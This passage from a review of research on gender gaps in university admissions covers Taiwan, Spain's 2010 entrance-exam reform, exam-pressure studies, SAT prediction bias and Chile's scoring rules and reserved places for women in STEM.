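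However, exam results and choices are harder to separate than the terms "pipeline" and "choice" suggest. Taiwanese women and men had similar scores in Chinese and English, but men did better in mathematics and science. These differences explain about a third of the gap in the number of STEM applications. The ten-system study identifies top scorers by their average across the compulsory subjects. A woman with 95 in languages and 85 in mathematics has the same average as a man with the reverse, but he has more reason to apply to engineering. Part of the choice gap is therefore probably a difference in exam results by subject.

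High scores in mathematics or science also raised the number of STEM programs that men applied to by much more than they did for women. Improving only girls' results in these subjects would therefore close less of the gap than the difference in scores suggests.

Applicants make some of the decisions behind their ranked lists years earlier. Delaney and Devereux, in *Understanding Gender Differences in STEM*, analyzed the lists of all school leavers who applied to college in Ireland, where the gender gap in STEM was 22 percentage points. School subjects and grades explained about 13 of those points, and subjects mattered more than grades. A girl who drops physics at 15 appears in the records at 18 as someone who did not choose engineering. Whether to count her earlier decision as preparation or as choice is partly a matter of definition.

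Fillmore and colleagues compared girls and boys with the same exam scores within each Taiwanese high school and found that the gap in STEM applications varied widely, with no gap at some schools. It tended to be smaller where the principal was a woman, where local incomes were higher, and where women's earnings were closer to men's. It was larger at schools with better exam results and, surprisingly, at those with more female teachers. These are correlations, and families who choose different schools may differ in ways that also affect what their daughters apply for. Still, a gap that disappears at some schools is unlikely to be entirely innate. Similar national averages across the ten countries are compatible with large differences within each country.

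Ahimbisibwe and colleagues list several possible causes. Women may know less about STEM careers, see few women in them, expect discrimination, or place more value on flexible and stable jobs. The admission records show what applicants listed but not why, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish among these causes or to separate a woman's own wishes from her parents'. Family pressure on applicants can be strong (see the section on China). Surveys of the same applicants would help. If the main cause were missing information, telling school pupils about salaries and careers might work, but it would do little for women who know the careers well and expect to be treated badly in them.

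### When departments set their own tests

Fillmore and colleagues tested for discrimination against women who apply by comparing how each Taiwanese program ranked women and men with the same scores on the national exam. Most programs ranked women higher. STEM programs with no women on their faculty placed them about ten positions higher on average. These results are evidence that programs were not generally biased against women at the decision stage. As with Berkeley's department A, they do not show favoritism toward women, because the researchers had no data on school grades, essays or interviews.

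Yu and Su had those missing items for National Taiwan University, the country's most prestigious university. Its departments first use the national exam to select two or three times as many applicants as they have places. They then score each applicant's dossier, which contains a school transcript, personal statements and examples of earlier work. Some also hold interviews or set their own test, such as writing mathematical proofs or computer code. The departments combine the results into a final score using published weights.

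Yu and Su analyzed 8,478 applications that reached the second round in 2022 and 2023. Among applicants to the same department with similar national exam scores, school grades and backgrounds, women scored 0.5 points higher than men on dossiers and 1.1 points higher in interviews, on scales of 0 to 100. They scored 4.5 points lower on the departments' own tests. This gap was larger in departments with more male students, reaching about 5 points where three quarters of students were men. Neither the dossier and interview results nor the national findings of Fillmore and colleagues suggest that professors in male-dominated fields mark women down.

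Yu and Su ranked the same applicants by the national exam alone to see whether the extra assessments had changed who got in. About 30% of applications would have had a different result. Outside STEM, the extra assessments helped women more than men. In STEM they made no difference on balance, because women's gains from dossiers and interviews were offset by their losses on the tests. In departments where more than about two thirds of students were men, women's advantage disappeared or became a disadvantage.

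Women's chances of admission relative to men's were about 11 percentage points lower in departments that required their own test than in other departments. The test's weight in the final score made little difference. If the tests caused the difference between departments, it should have been larger where they counted for more, so departments that set tests may differ from the rest in some other way.

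Yu and Su suggest that women do worse because the tests go beyond the school curriculum and put selected applicants in direct competition for a few places. The tests may also measure skills that matter for the degree and are more common among the male applicants, for instance because more of them program as a hobby. An outcome test, which compares the later grades of women and men with the same admission score, could help decide between these explanations.

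## Spain's 2010 reform: giving the entrance exam more weight

In 2010, Spain raised the weight of the regional entrance exam from 40% to as much as 57% of the composite score. The reform allowed researchers to run the kind of outcome test that could help explain women's lower results on National Taiwan University's departmental tests. Arenas and Calsamiglia (*Management Science*) used records from Catalonia to examine who gained and who lost, and how well similar applicants had been doing at university.

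### The two formulas

At the end of high school, applicants in Catalonia take an exam in core subjects (Catalan, Spanish, English, and either philosophy or history) and in up to three subjects from their own track, such as economics or mathematics. Until 2009 the formula was

composite score = (60 × school grades + 40 × exam) / 100

From 2010 it was

composite score = (60 × school grades + 40 × general exam + b × subject B + c × subject C) / 140

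The general exam covers the core subjects and one track subject. Subjects B and C are the other two track subjects. Their weights, b and c, are 10 or 20 depending on how relevant the subject is to the program, or zero if the applicant skips that paper. When both are 20, the exam counts for 80/140, or 57%. About half of applicants had this maximum weight. Roughly 15% skipped both papers, which limited them to 71% of the highest possible score.

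The reform was meant to give more credit for subjects related to the degree an applicant wanted. As a side effect, it raised the exam's overall weight, although Spain had lowered that weight from 50% to 40% in 2000 to reward years of work and make applicants less dependent on a single test.

In a hypothetical case, a woman has better school grades and a man has a better exam result. Each applicant's own scores are the same across exam subjects, and both have the maximum exam weight.

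| | School grades | Exam | Score before 2010 | Score from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.90 | 7.64 |
| Man | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.84 | 7.86 |

She ranks ahead of him under the old formula and behind him under the new one. She leads by 0.7 points in school grades and he leads by 0.9 on the exam, so she comes first only if school grades count for more than about 56% of the total. At a program with a cut-off of 7.85, she would have got in before the reform and he would have got in after it.

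### What happened to women's scores

Spain was also in a recession around 2010, and university enrollment was rising, so Arenas and Calsamiglia compared the change in women's scores with the change in men's over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the reform. That is plausible because women's lead had been steady from 2006 to 2009.

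The records cover about 183,000 people who applied between 2006 and 2012. Women's composite scores were on average 0.14 standard deviations higher than men's before the reform and 0.08 higher after it. The drop of about 0.06 hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for applicants' schools, postal codes, and parents' education and occupations. The drop is about as large as the difference in scores between people born in January and those born in December, who are the youngest in their school year.

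Among public-school applicants after the reform, weighted to resemble all applicants, women led men by 0.21 standard deviations in school grades and by a statistically insignificant 0.02 on the exam. The new formula gave less weight to school grades, where women were ahead. In Chile, women also lead in school grades, but men lead on the exams, by 35 points in mathematics and 21 in science, according to Li and Mourifié.

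Arenas and Calsamiglia also recalculated the post-reform scores with the old weights, which gave women a lead of 0.12. The change in weights therefore accounts for about 70% of the drop. There is little evidence that either sex changed its behavior. The rest of the drop could mean that men responded more than women did to the exam's greater importance, for instance by studying harder, but it is only about as large as its standard error and changes sign if the public-school sample is left unweighted.

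The reform also gave track subjects more weight within the exam, but this did not affect women and men differently. The gender gap on the exam was nearly the same under either set of subject weights, and women and men were about equally likely to take the extra papers.

### Fewer women in selective programs

The researchers predicted applicants' scores from their backgrounds, then divided the applicants into four equal groups by predicted score. In the top two groups, women's scores fell by about 0.11 standard deviations relative to men's. In the bottom two, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

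The number of women going to university stayed the same because most of the women who lost points were in no danger of missing out on a place. They were, however, competing for programs with high cut-off scores. In programs above the median selectivity, the female share fell by about 3 percentage points relative to programs below it. If the two halves were the same size and the overall female share stayed constant, this would mean a fall of 1.5 points in the more selective half and a rise of 1.5 points in the other.

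The researchers measured each program's selectivity by its cut-off before the reform, because the reform itself could move the cut-offs. For example, if women and men applied to entirely different programs, lower scores for women would reduce the cut-offs of the programs women applied to without changing who got in.

Most of the women affected moved to a less selective program in the same field rather than leaving science or switching to teaching, but the move may still have lowered their pay. The researchers had no data on these women's later earnings, so they used a survey of earlier graduates to estimate what people from each field and university typically earned four years after graduating. Women's expected pay fell by about 2% relative to men's (1.4% to 3.6%, depending on the method), compared with an existing gap of a little over 20%. These estimates assume that a program affects pay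 as much for the students the reform moved as it did for earlier students.

### The outcome test

If the old formula had overrated women, the reform would have corrected a mistake. In that case, the women who stood to lose from it should have been doing worse at university than other students admitted with the same score. Arenas and Calsamiglia checked this with an outcome test on students who had enrolled before the reform.

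The researchers first had to identify who was likely to gain or lose from the reform. They could not apply the new formula to past applicants because the data from before 2010 contained only composite scores, not separate school and exam results. Instead, they trained one model on applicants before the reform and another on applicants after it. Both models predicted composite scores from gender, school, postal code, month of birth, and parents' education and occupations. The difference between the two predictions is the expected gain or loss for an applicant with those characteristics. On average, women were expected to lose 0.03 standard deviations and men to gain 0.045.

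The second step used records from Catalonia's three main public universities. For each student, the researchers calculated the share of attempted credits passed, compared it with that of others in the same program and year, and adjusted for admission score. The table gives the averages in standard deviations. A positive number means students did better than expected from their admission scores.

| | Expected to lose from the reform | Expected to gain from the reform |
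|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Men | −0.11 | −0.05 |

Women who were likely to lose from the reform had been performing 0.05 standard deviations better than men who were likely to gain, a small but statistically significant difference. By Cleary's rule, the old formula already under-predicted women's performance, and the reform lowered their scores further.

The result reverses when we compare people of the same gender. Among both women and men, those who stood to gain from the reform had been doing 0.06 standard deviations better at university than those who stood to lose. Within each gender, then, exam performance was the better predictor of university performance.

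Both findings can be true. Suppose that, within each gender, students with higher exam results do better at university, but that women do better there than men with the same exam result. Giving the exam more weight then helps a university choose among women and among men, but it also leads the university to admit too few women. If the law allowed it, a university could in principle keep the benefit without admitting too few women by comparing each applicant's exam result only with those of applicants of the same gender (see the section on Chile).

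The researchers used students' backgrounds to infer who would gain or lose from the reform, so the pattern within each gender may partly reflect differences between schools. Pupils from a school that marks strictly have low grades for their ability. They would gain from a heavier exam weight and also do better at university than their old scores predicted, even if the exam were no better than grades at ranking pupils within a school. The results also come largely from social science students. Engineering students make up only 5% of the sample, compared with 23% of all students, so the study provides little evidence about engineering, where the shortage of women causes most concern.

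Results after the reform are consistent with a worse match between some women and their programs. Relative to men's, women's share of credits passed fell by 1.3 percentage points and their graduation rate fell by 1.9 points, although both estimates are only marginally significant. This pattern also fits women's move to less selective programs, where students pass fewer of their credits than students with the same entry scores in more selective programs.

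### Exam pressure and preparation

The reform shows the effect of giving an exam more weight, but not why women's lead in school grades largely disappears on the exam. One explanation is that women and men respond differently to pressure. In laboratory experiments, competition tends to improve men's performance more than women's.

In *Gender Gap under Pressure* (2018), Cai, Lu, Pan and Zhong looked for the same effect in a real exam. They compared Chinese students' results on the gaokao, the national college entrance exam, with their results on a mock version. Women did worse relative to men on the real exam than on the mock. The same students took both, so a difference in ability cannot easily explain the change. It could mean that women did worse under pressure or that men tried less hard on the mock.

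In the second phase of the entrance exam at the University of Campinas in Brazil, some subjects count double, depending on the program an applicant has chosen, so two applicants can take the same physics paper with different amounts at stake. *Gender and task rewards in exams* (Borges and Estevan, 2025) describes their research with Louis-Philippe Morin, which found that women did worse relative to men in the subjects that counted double, by 9% of the typical variation in one applicant's results. Women left more of those questions blank, while men were more likely to answer them incorrectly. Men also concentrated their effort on the double-weighted subjects, while women spread theirs more evenly. Some of the gap may therefore reflect strategy more than nerves.

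Closing the gap would have raised women's overall admission rate by only 1.1%, although the effect was larger in competitive programs such as medicine and economics. The effect on admissions also did not explain the difference between men's and women's later pay, nearly two thirds of which was associated with their choice of field.

Anxiety is another possible cause. *Bioscience Students in Physics Courses With Higher Test Anxiety Have Lower Grades* (2025) covers two introductory physics courses in which women reported more test anxiety than men. In the first course, women did worse than men on exams but not significantly worse on homework. In the second, graded similarly, there was no significant gap on exams either. If anxiety alone explained the exam gap, the gap should have appeared in both courses. More of the men may have taken advanced physics in high school, which would have helped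 them most in the first course.

The gap can also open before exam day. French students who want to enter an elite engineering school spend two or three years in preparatory classes and then take national exams. Bonneau and Dousset studied applicants from 2015 to 2023 in *Gender Gap in High-Stakes Exams* (2026). Women were 25% of students at the engineering schools but 20% at the most selective tenth of them. Yet among students in preparatory classes, 59% of the women had finished high school with highest honors, compared with 47% of the men.

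Bonneau and Dousset followed the gap through each stage of the process. The largest contributor was a difference in performance that grew during the preparatory years. Women also did worse on the entrance exams than men with the same results just beforehand, and they were less likely to apply to the most selective schools.

In the second year, many preparatory programs put their strongest students in "star" classes, which have more demanding teaching and frequent rankings. Men in star classes were 6 percentage points more likely than comparable women to enter a school in the top tenth. In standard classes, the gap was 2.7 points. Differences between the students in each kind of class could explain this, so Bonneau and Dousset also compared students who just made it into a star class with those who just missed out. Getting in more than doubled men's chances of entering a top school but made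 no significant difference to women's.

The competitive classes therefore widened the gap by helping men rather than harming women. This weakens the common explanation that women freeze under pressure, at least for these students. It also means that lowering an exam's weight would leave part of the problem in place, because the men in star classes had become better prepared. Access to the top schools also affects pay. A year after graduation, women earned €1,260 a year less than men, but only €380 less after accounting for how selective their schools were.

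### Whether entrance tests under-predict women's grades

Studies in the United States and Sweden have found the same kind of under-prediction as in Catalonia. The largest recent one, *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), comes from the College Board, which runs the SAT, and covers 223,858 students at 171 institutions. The researchers predicted each student's first-year grades from SAT scores, high school grades, or both, and compared the predictions with the actual grades. In the table, a positive number means the group did better than predicted, on a scale where the top grade is 4.

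| Prediction based on | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | +0.12 | −0.16 | 0.28 |
| High school grades | +0.06 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Both | +0.09 | −0.11 | 0.20 |

All three predictions underrate women and overrate men, and the SAT alone does so twice as much as school grades. Adding the SAT to school grades makes the prediction more accurate overall but increases the error for women. School grades alone over-predict black students' results by 0.18, and adding the SAT reduces this to 0.10. A university that drops the test to be fairer to women may therefore increase the error for black students.

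Marini and colleagues consider these errors minor because each group's average error is less than 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a "small" effect. That standard is too lenient for admissions, where women compete with men. If both measures predict the same grade for a woman and a man, her actual grade will on average be 0.20 points higher than his. This gap is about a quarter of the standard deviation of first-year grades (0.81), so it exceeds the threshold.

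Some of the difference may come from the courses students take. If women choose subjects with more generous grading, they will do better than predicted even if the test measures their ability correctly. Karlsson and Wikström (2021), in *Gender differences in admission scores and first-year university achievement*, matched women and men with similar admission scores among 8,971 people who entered university in Sweden in 2012. Women did better than the men they were matched with, whether admitted through school grades or the national admission test, and the difference was larger for the test. Women's advantage tended to shrink when the comparison was within a field of study, which suggests that course choice is part of the explanation.

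*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed American study, found "no calibration bias" in scores on the SAT and the ACT, the other main US admission test, at several highly selective colleges. This result is compatible with under-prediction for women, because the study tested whether the scores underrate students from poorer families, less advantaged schools or underrepresented minorities. It adjusted for gender but did not test for the same bias between women and men.

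### The case for exams

Friedman and colleagues do provide strong evidence that exams are useful. Among students with similar backgrounds, those who scored 1600 on the SAT had first-year grades more than 0.4 points higher than those who scored 1200. For a comparable difference in high school grades, 4.0 instead of 3.2, the gap was less than 0.1 points. Studies of less selective universities have had mixed results, and some found that school grades predict better. One likely reason for the difference is that nearly all applicants to the most selective colleges have top grades, so grades do little to distinguish them.

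Grade inflation makes this worse. *An In-Depth Exploration of SAT Math Scores* (Westrick, Marini and Shaw, 2025), another College Board report, compared students who entered 54 US institutions in 2018 and 2022. Their average high school grades rose by 0.23 standard deviations between the two years, while their SAT scores fell by the same amount. Even among students who reported an A+ average in high school, first-year mathematics grades rose steadily with the SAT mathematics score, from 1.9 in the lowest band to 3.5 in the highest. This supports giving exams some weight at selective programs, which are also where women lost places because of the Spanish reform.

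But grade inflation does not explain why women have better school grades than men. In a separate comparison of students who entered 22 institutions in 2017 and 2021, *Pre- and Post-Covid College Readiness* (Westrick, Marini and Shaw, 2025) found that men's high school grades had risen slightly more than women's.

Another advantage of exams is that everyone faces the same questions and marking standards, whereas an 8 from a strict school may represent more learning than a 9 from a lenient one. This matters most for differences between schools and regions. It would also matter for gender if teachers favored girls, for instance by rewarding good behavior. There is some evidence of bias in grading, but it does not always favor girls. Wikström and Wikström (2014), in *Who benefits from university admissions tests?*, compared Swedish pupils' grades with their test results. Among pupils with a non-Swedish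 background, teachers seemed to grade boys more leniently than girls in mathematics and girls more leniently than boys in verbal subjects.

If teachers generally gave girls higher grades than they deserved, women should do worse at university than their school grades predict. In both the American and the Swedish data, women do better than predicted. This is good evidence against a large bias in girls' favor, unless university teachers share that bias or women choose more generously graded courses.

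A better explanation is that school grades and exams measure partly different things. In Sweden, women lead in school grades by a third of a standard deviation, and men lead on the admission test by the same amount. In *Explaining gender gap variation across assessment forms*, Graetz and Karimi (2022) found that differences in motivation and effort explain up to 60% of women's lead in grades. Differences in cognitive skills explain 40% of men's lead on the test, but these come from who chooses to take the voluntary test. Motivation and effort also help people finish a degree, so universities have reason to reward them. Sweden admits some students on their grades and others on the test, and how it divides places between the two groups affects how many women get in.

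## Chile: changing the scoring rule to admit more women to science and engineering

Spain's reform gave the entrance exam more weight and reduced the number of women in selective programs. Researchers have estimated the effect of giving the exam less weight in Chile. For all applicants, Chile has added class rank to the composite score and stopped deducting points for wrong answers on the exam. It has also created extra places in science and engineering that are open only to women.

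### Scores and placements in 2010

Li and Mourifié studied 47,644 men and 49,494 women who applied in 2010. School grades made up 20% to 40% of the admission score in all 962 programs, and no more than 30% in 71% of them. Chile put grades and exam results on the same scale, from 150 to 850 points. On the exams, men averaged 35 points more than women in mathematics, 29 in history, 21 in science and 2 in language, while women averaged 28 points more in school grades.

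How much these differences matter depends on a program's weights. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k CandidatesSelection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) describes a sought-after engineering degree that counts mathematics for 45%, school grades for 30%, science for 15% and language for 10%. With the national averages from 2010, men would gain about 19 points over women from the exams and lose about 8 from school grades, so their composite score for this degree would be about 11 points higher. Across all programs, men's composite scores averaged 7 points higher than women's. At the 90th percentile, which matters more for selective programs, men led by 12 points.

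35.9% of men and 22.8% of women got a place in STEM or medicine, a gap of 13 points. Li and Mourifié count all health professions, including nursing, as medicine. The gap in engineering alone is probably wider, because women made up 70% of Chile's students in health and education in 2024 but only 21% in STEM, according to *Abrir las puertas para la transformación* by Figueroa Arce and Martínez Rebolledo.

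Some of the gender gap comes from the programs applicants list. STEM and medicine made up 62% of the programs men listed and 49% of those women listed. Women listed these fields about 0.78 times as often as men but were admitted to them only 0.64 times as often, so changing the scoring rule could narrow the gap somewhat.

### Estimating the effect of an untried rule

Li and Mourifié could not simply rerun the 2010 assignment with new scores. A new rule can bring programs within an applicant's reach that she never listed, and nobody knows whether she would want them. Economists usually fill this gap with a statistical model of preferences. Such models often assume that, among applicants with similar backgrounds, high and low scorers want the same things. Li and Mourifié relied instead on what each applicant's list and placement reveal:

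1. An applicant prefers the program she got to every other program whose cut-off she reached.
2. She prefers programs higher on her list to those lower down. If she listed fewer than the eight programs allowed, she would rather have no place than attend a program she left off.
3. If she listed a program that is hard to enter and left off an easier one, she prefers the harder one.

The first rule alone reveals fewer than 400 comparisons between pairs of programs for the average applicant. All three together reveal about 5,300.

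Li and Mourifié then recalculated everyone's composite score under a new rule. Many assignments are possible under the new scores because the comparisons do not fully determine every applicant's preferences. They used an optimization program to find the smallest and largest gender gaps among these assignments, so their result is a range. If the three rules hold, the gap cannot exceed the upper limit, whatever applicants' remaining preferences are.

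They first simulated a minimum weight on school grades. A minimum of 60% or less might not have reduced the gap, which was 13.2 points in their calculations. If grades had to count for at least 80% of the score, the gap would have been at most 12.1 points.

The second simulation kept each program's weights but used within-gender standardization, which compares each applicant's exam result with those of others of the same gender:

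standardized score = (exam score − average for that gender) / standard deviation for that gender

The published figures imply a standard deviation in mathematics of about 91 points for men and 85 for women. A woman with 650 points is 1.03 standard deviations above the women's average of 562. A man would need about 690 points to be as far above the men's average of 597. The adjustment grows with the score because women's scores are less spread out than men's. It amounts to 35 points for an average woman, 40 for a woman with 650 and 46 for a woman with 750.

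Under this rule, the gap would be at most 9.8 points, at least a quarter smaller than in 2010. The effect would be larger among high scorers. At the 90th percentile of mathematics and language results, the gap would fall from 16.4 points to at most 7.9.

Li and Mourifié conclude that standardization appears to work better than putting 80% of the weight on grades, but this does not follow from two upper limits on the gap alone, because the true gap under either rule could be lower. For the engineering degree described above, standardization would turn men's average lead of 11 points into a lead of about 8 for women, while an 80% weight on grades would give women a lead of about 17. Averages do not determine who passes a cut-off, but they suggest that the heavier weight on grades could have the stronger effect. The heavier weight also reorders applicants more, so more of them could reach programs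 they had not listed, which probably widens the range of possible results.

The estimates have other limits. To make the computation manageable, Li and Mourifié used a representative 10% of applicants. In a sample of that size, the gap itself has a standard error of about 0.9 points. (The change between two rules is more precise, since the same people appear under both.)

The second rule about preferences is also a strong assumption. About 82% of lists had room for more programs, and the simulation treats every program left off a list as unwanted. A woman who left out engineering because she expected to miss the cut-off therefore counts as someone who would refuse a place. If many women did this, a new rule could narrow the gap by more than the simulation allows. Li and Mourifié also developed a more cautious version but did not use it for the main results. It considers only programs that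 an applicant could plausibly get into, based on recent cut-offs, and yields about 1,300 comparisons per applicant instead of 5,300.

The simulation also holds effort constant. If grades counted for 80%, pupils would have more reason to work for them, and parents would have more reason to press teachers for higher marks or look for a lenient school. Nobody knows how these responses would affect the gender gap.

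Chile no longer uses the formula or the exam it used in 2010. Officials described the gender gap in the compulsory tests for 2026 as small or negligible, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *231 mil personas están habilitadas para postular a las universidades* (2026). The gap may not have shrunk, however, because a common convention counts differences of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations as small, and the 2010 gap in mathematics was about 0.4.

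### Changes that apply to everyone

A university could give school grades more weight in order to admit students who are more likely to graduate, regardless of gender. In Li and Mourifié's data, 100 extra points in school grades multiplied the odds of graduating by about 1.76, compared with 1.31 for 100 extra points on the exams.

Mathioudakis and colleagues found something similar for the engineering degree. Among about 3,000 students admitted from 2010 to 2014, the weights that best predicted first-year results were 48% for school grades, 27% for science, 24% for mathematics and 2% for language. With the 2010 national averages, this formula would cut men's lead from 11 points to about 1. The data cover only admitted students, so using the formula for admissions assumes that the same pattern holds below the cut-off.

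But grades from different schools are hard to compare. In 2013 Chile added class rank to the composite score, comparing each applicant's grades with those of others at her school. A school that gives everyone high marks does not improve anyone's rank, but a good pupil at a very strong school may rank lower than she would elsewhere. Since women have higher grades on average, class rank should help them if it replaces part of the exam's weight, but it should affect the gender gap much less if it replaces part of the weight on grades. Mathioudakis and colleagues cite an evaluation of the 2013 change as evidence that adjusting the weights has had "some effectiveness" in Chile.

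Another option is to change how the exam is marked. Some multiple-choice exams deduct a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, so that blind guessing gains nothing. With five options and a deduction of a quarter of a point, a random guess earns on average

1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0

But someone who can rule out two of the options has a one-in-three chance of being right, and gains on average

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a point

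Anyone who skips 12 such questions gives up about two points.

Women seem to skip more test questions than men when wrong answers are penalized. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* describes an experiment with practice questions for the SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When wrong answers lost points, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were just as confident. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap.

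Chile later removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national exam, so Coffman and Klinowski (2020) could study the effect on real applicants in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*. The large gender gap in skipped questions shrank. Gender gaps in results also narrowed in mathematics, social science and chemistry, mainly among high scorers, who compete for the most selective programs.

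Penalties do not always hurt women. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports a field experiment with more than 500 students in a microeconomics course at a Spanish university, where the final exam had one part with penalties and one without. Women did better than men on both parts, and by a wider margin on the part with penalties. One course exam is weaker evidence about university entrance than a national policy change, but the result shows that the effect of penalties depends on the setting.

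Removing the penalty for wrong answers is probably the easiest to defend of the measures tried in Chile, because it treats all applicants alike and willingness to guess has no obvious connection with being a good engineer.

### Bonus points

A bonus adds a fixed number of points to each woman's composite score, which in effect lowers the cut-off for women. With a bonus of 10 points, a program that requires 730 from men requires 720 from women.

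Mathioudakis and colleagues calculated bonuses for the engineering degree using data on about 3,500 people who applied in 2017. They first switched to the weights that best predicted first-year grades, then looked for the bonus that best balanced students' expected performance with equal admission rates, putting most of the emphasis on equal rates. The bonus was 9.4 points for women, 30 for applicants from families with below-median incomes, and 35 for those from public schools. The top applicant scored about 833 and the last one admitted scored between 722 and 733, so the researchers called the gender bonus negligible. They saw a stronger case for helping applicants from poorer families.

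The results also suggest that a university may not need a separate rule for women. A bonus balanced the two aims clearly better than any change in the weights for income and school type, but its advantage was smaller for gender.

They also proved that every bonus admits the same people as some quota. For example, if a 10-point bonus raises women's share of places from 22% to 25%, a quota of 25% would admit the same women and men. The two policies differ only when the applicants change. If unusually strong women apply the next year, the bonus lets their share rise above 25%, while the quota keeps it at 25% and reduces the difference in cut-offs. A university has to announce its rules before it knows who will apply, so it can fix either the size of the advantage or the number of women, but not both.

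### Reserved places

The University of Chile's engineering faculty began admitting more women from its waiting list in 2014. By 2023 about 30 programs nationwide reserved places for women, according to *Cuotas de Género* (2023), a design paper from DEMRE, the University of Chile department that runs the national exam. Many of the universities offering these programs contacted women on their waiting lists one by one. Women were 27.5% of the people selected for STEM programs that year.

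Since the 2024 intake, the national system has assigned such places automatically under a policy called Más Mujeres Científicas ("More Women Scientists"), or +MC. The Diario Oficial's *Establece políticas de cuotas de equidad de género* (2025) sets out the current rules. Each science or technology program may add places for women, up to 20% of its regular places. The algorithm first fills the regular places by composite score, regardless of gender. It then gives the extra places to the highest-scoring women on the program's waiting list who meet its usual minimum requirements. Women do not apply separately, and the civil registry determines who counts as a woman. If the waiting list runs out of eligible women, the remaining places lapse.

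The cut-off for women is the score of the last woman admitted to an extra place, so it is not set in advance. Suppose a program has 100 regular places, a cut-off of 700 and 20 extra places for women. If the twentieth woman on the waiting list has 676 points, the cut-off for women is 676. A man with 699 points does not get in, although the policy has not taken a regular place from him. Women who accept an extra place may also free regular places in programs they ranked lower.

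The table combines figures from Figueroa Arce and Martínez Rebolledo with 2026 results from Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Selección en universidades consolida resultados al alza* (2026). The last column covers everyone selected for science and technology programs, by any route.

| Intake | Universities | Programs | Extra places | Places filled | Women's share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | – | – | 27.2% |
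| 2024 | 39 | 410 | 2,358 | 1,119 (47%) | 30.2% |
| 2025 | 42 | 474 | 2,836 | 1,562 (55%) | 32.0% |
| 2026 | 44 | 513 | 3,358 | 1,807 (54%) | 32.1% |

The government later revised some of these shares slightly. In its 2026 announcement, for example, it gave the previous year's share as 31.7%, which makes the latest increase 0.4 percentage points. The government aims for women to make up 40% of STEM students in all of higher education.

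In 2025, universities selected 10,211 women for these fields, according to El Maule Informa, a regional news site. Without the 1,562 admitted through +MC, women's share would have been about 28.5% instead of 32.0%. The extra places therefore account for at most 3.5 of the 4.8 percentage points gained since 2023. Their effect is probably smaller, because some of these women would otherwise have entered another science or engineering program lower on their lists.

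Women's applications to these programs also rose, by 6.5% in 2024 and 13.9% in 2025. Figueroa Arce and Martínez Rebolledo suggest that the policy and its publicity led more women to see these careers as open to them. That is possible, but women's share was also rising for other reasons, and there is no comparison group to separate the policy's effect from those other causes.

About half of the extra places have gone unused each year. A place goes unused only when the program has no eligible woman left on its waiting list, so even a much lower cut-off for women would not have admitted more to those programs. In other programs, the limit on places does restrict how many women get in. The admissions director of USM, a technical university, told La Región Hoy that it offered 227 extra places and had more than a thousand women on its waiting lists. Letting popular programs exceed the 20% limit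 would probably admit more women than adding places in programs few women want to enter.

### Whether women's scores need correcting

Supporters of separate rules for women argue that the exam understates women's ability. If so, a woman is more able than a man with the same score, and adjusting her score makes the comparison more accurate.

The best Chilean evidence for this comes from *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* (Arias, Canals and colleagues, 2023), which compared twin brothers and sisters on two national tests. The first, in tenth grade, had no consequences for pupils, who never learned their individual results, and examiners could allow extra time. The second was the university entrance exam, which was competitive and strictly timed. In mathematics, boys were ahead on the first test and further ahead on the second, especially among high achievers. In language, girls were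 ahead on the first test but behind on the second.

Because twins grow up in the same household, differences between families cannot explain this. But the tests were about two years apart, and brothers and sisters may have chosen different subjects or prepared differently in that time. Some boys may also have put little effort into a test that did not count. Arias and colleagues could not tell whether competition, risk, low confidence or time pressure was responsible.

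The twins' results do not justify full standardization either. Boys led in mathematics even on the test without consequences, so pressure on exam day explains only part of their lead. Standardizing scores within each gender removes the whole lead, including any part that reflects girls' weaker preparation. It also does not change women's lead in school grades, which critics could call inconsistent. Supporters can reply that grades predict graduation well, and that women in Sweden and the United States do better at university than even their school grades predict.

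Radovic Sendra and colleagues (2024), in *A siete años de una política de acción afirmativa*, studied women who entered engineering at the University of Chile with lower scores through its reserved places. After adjusting for admission scores, they found no significant difference between these women's academic results and those of other students. This is good evidence that the women could do the work and that the special route did not hold them back. But if the score understated their ability, they should have done better than other students with the same score. The result supports reserved places as a way to admit more women who can do the work, but not the argument that the places correct for a score that understates women's ability.

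Much less is known about the national program. Its first students entered in 2024, and Figueroa Arce and Martínez Rebolledo write that researchers still need to study how these students progress.

*Affirmative Actions for Women in STEM* (2023), a comparison of Chilean universities, found that women admitted through reserved places saw their special entry as a source of discrimination, mainly by male classmates. At the University of Chile, those who entered before the feminist protests of 2018 often kept their special entry secret, while later entrants were more willing to defend it. The national program reduces this problem because it requires no separate application, so classmates can't easily tell who got an extra place.

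Critics mainly object that separate rules treat men and women with the same score differently. The man with 699 points in the example loses a place to a woman with 676, though he may have had no advantages that she lacked. Tokyo Medical University used the same technique to favor men by giving them bonus points. Chile's policy differs in important ways. It is public, adds places instead of taking them away, and aims to reduce an imbalance, but it still leaves the man on the waiting list.

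A rule that is lawful in Chile may also be unlawful elsewhere. In 1991 the US banned adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-off scores, by race or sex. The ban does not apply to university admissions, but it shows how a legislature might respond to standardizing scores within each gender. Changing the weights or the marking for everyone is less open to this objection.

The other weakness of all these measures is that they leave most of the gap between women's and men's choices in place. They can admit women who narrowly missed a program they had listed, but in the ten-system study, even top-scoring Chilean women were 24 percentage points less likely than men to rank STEM first.

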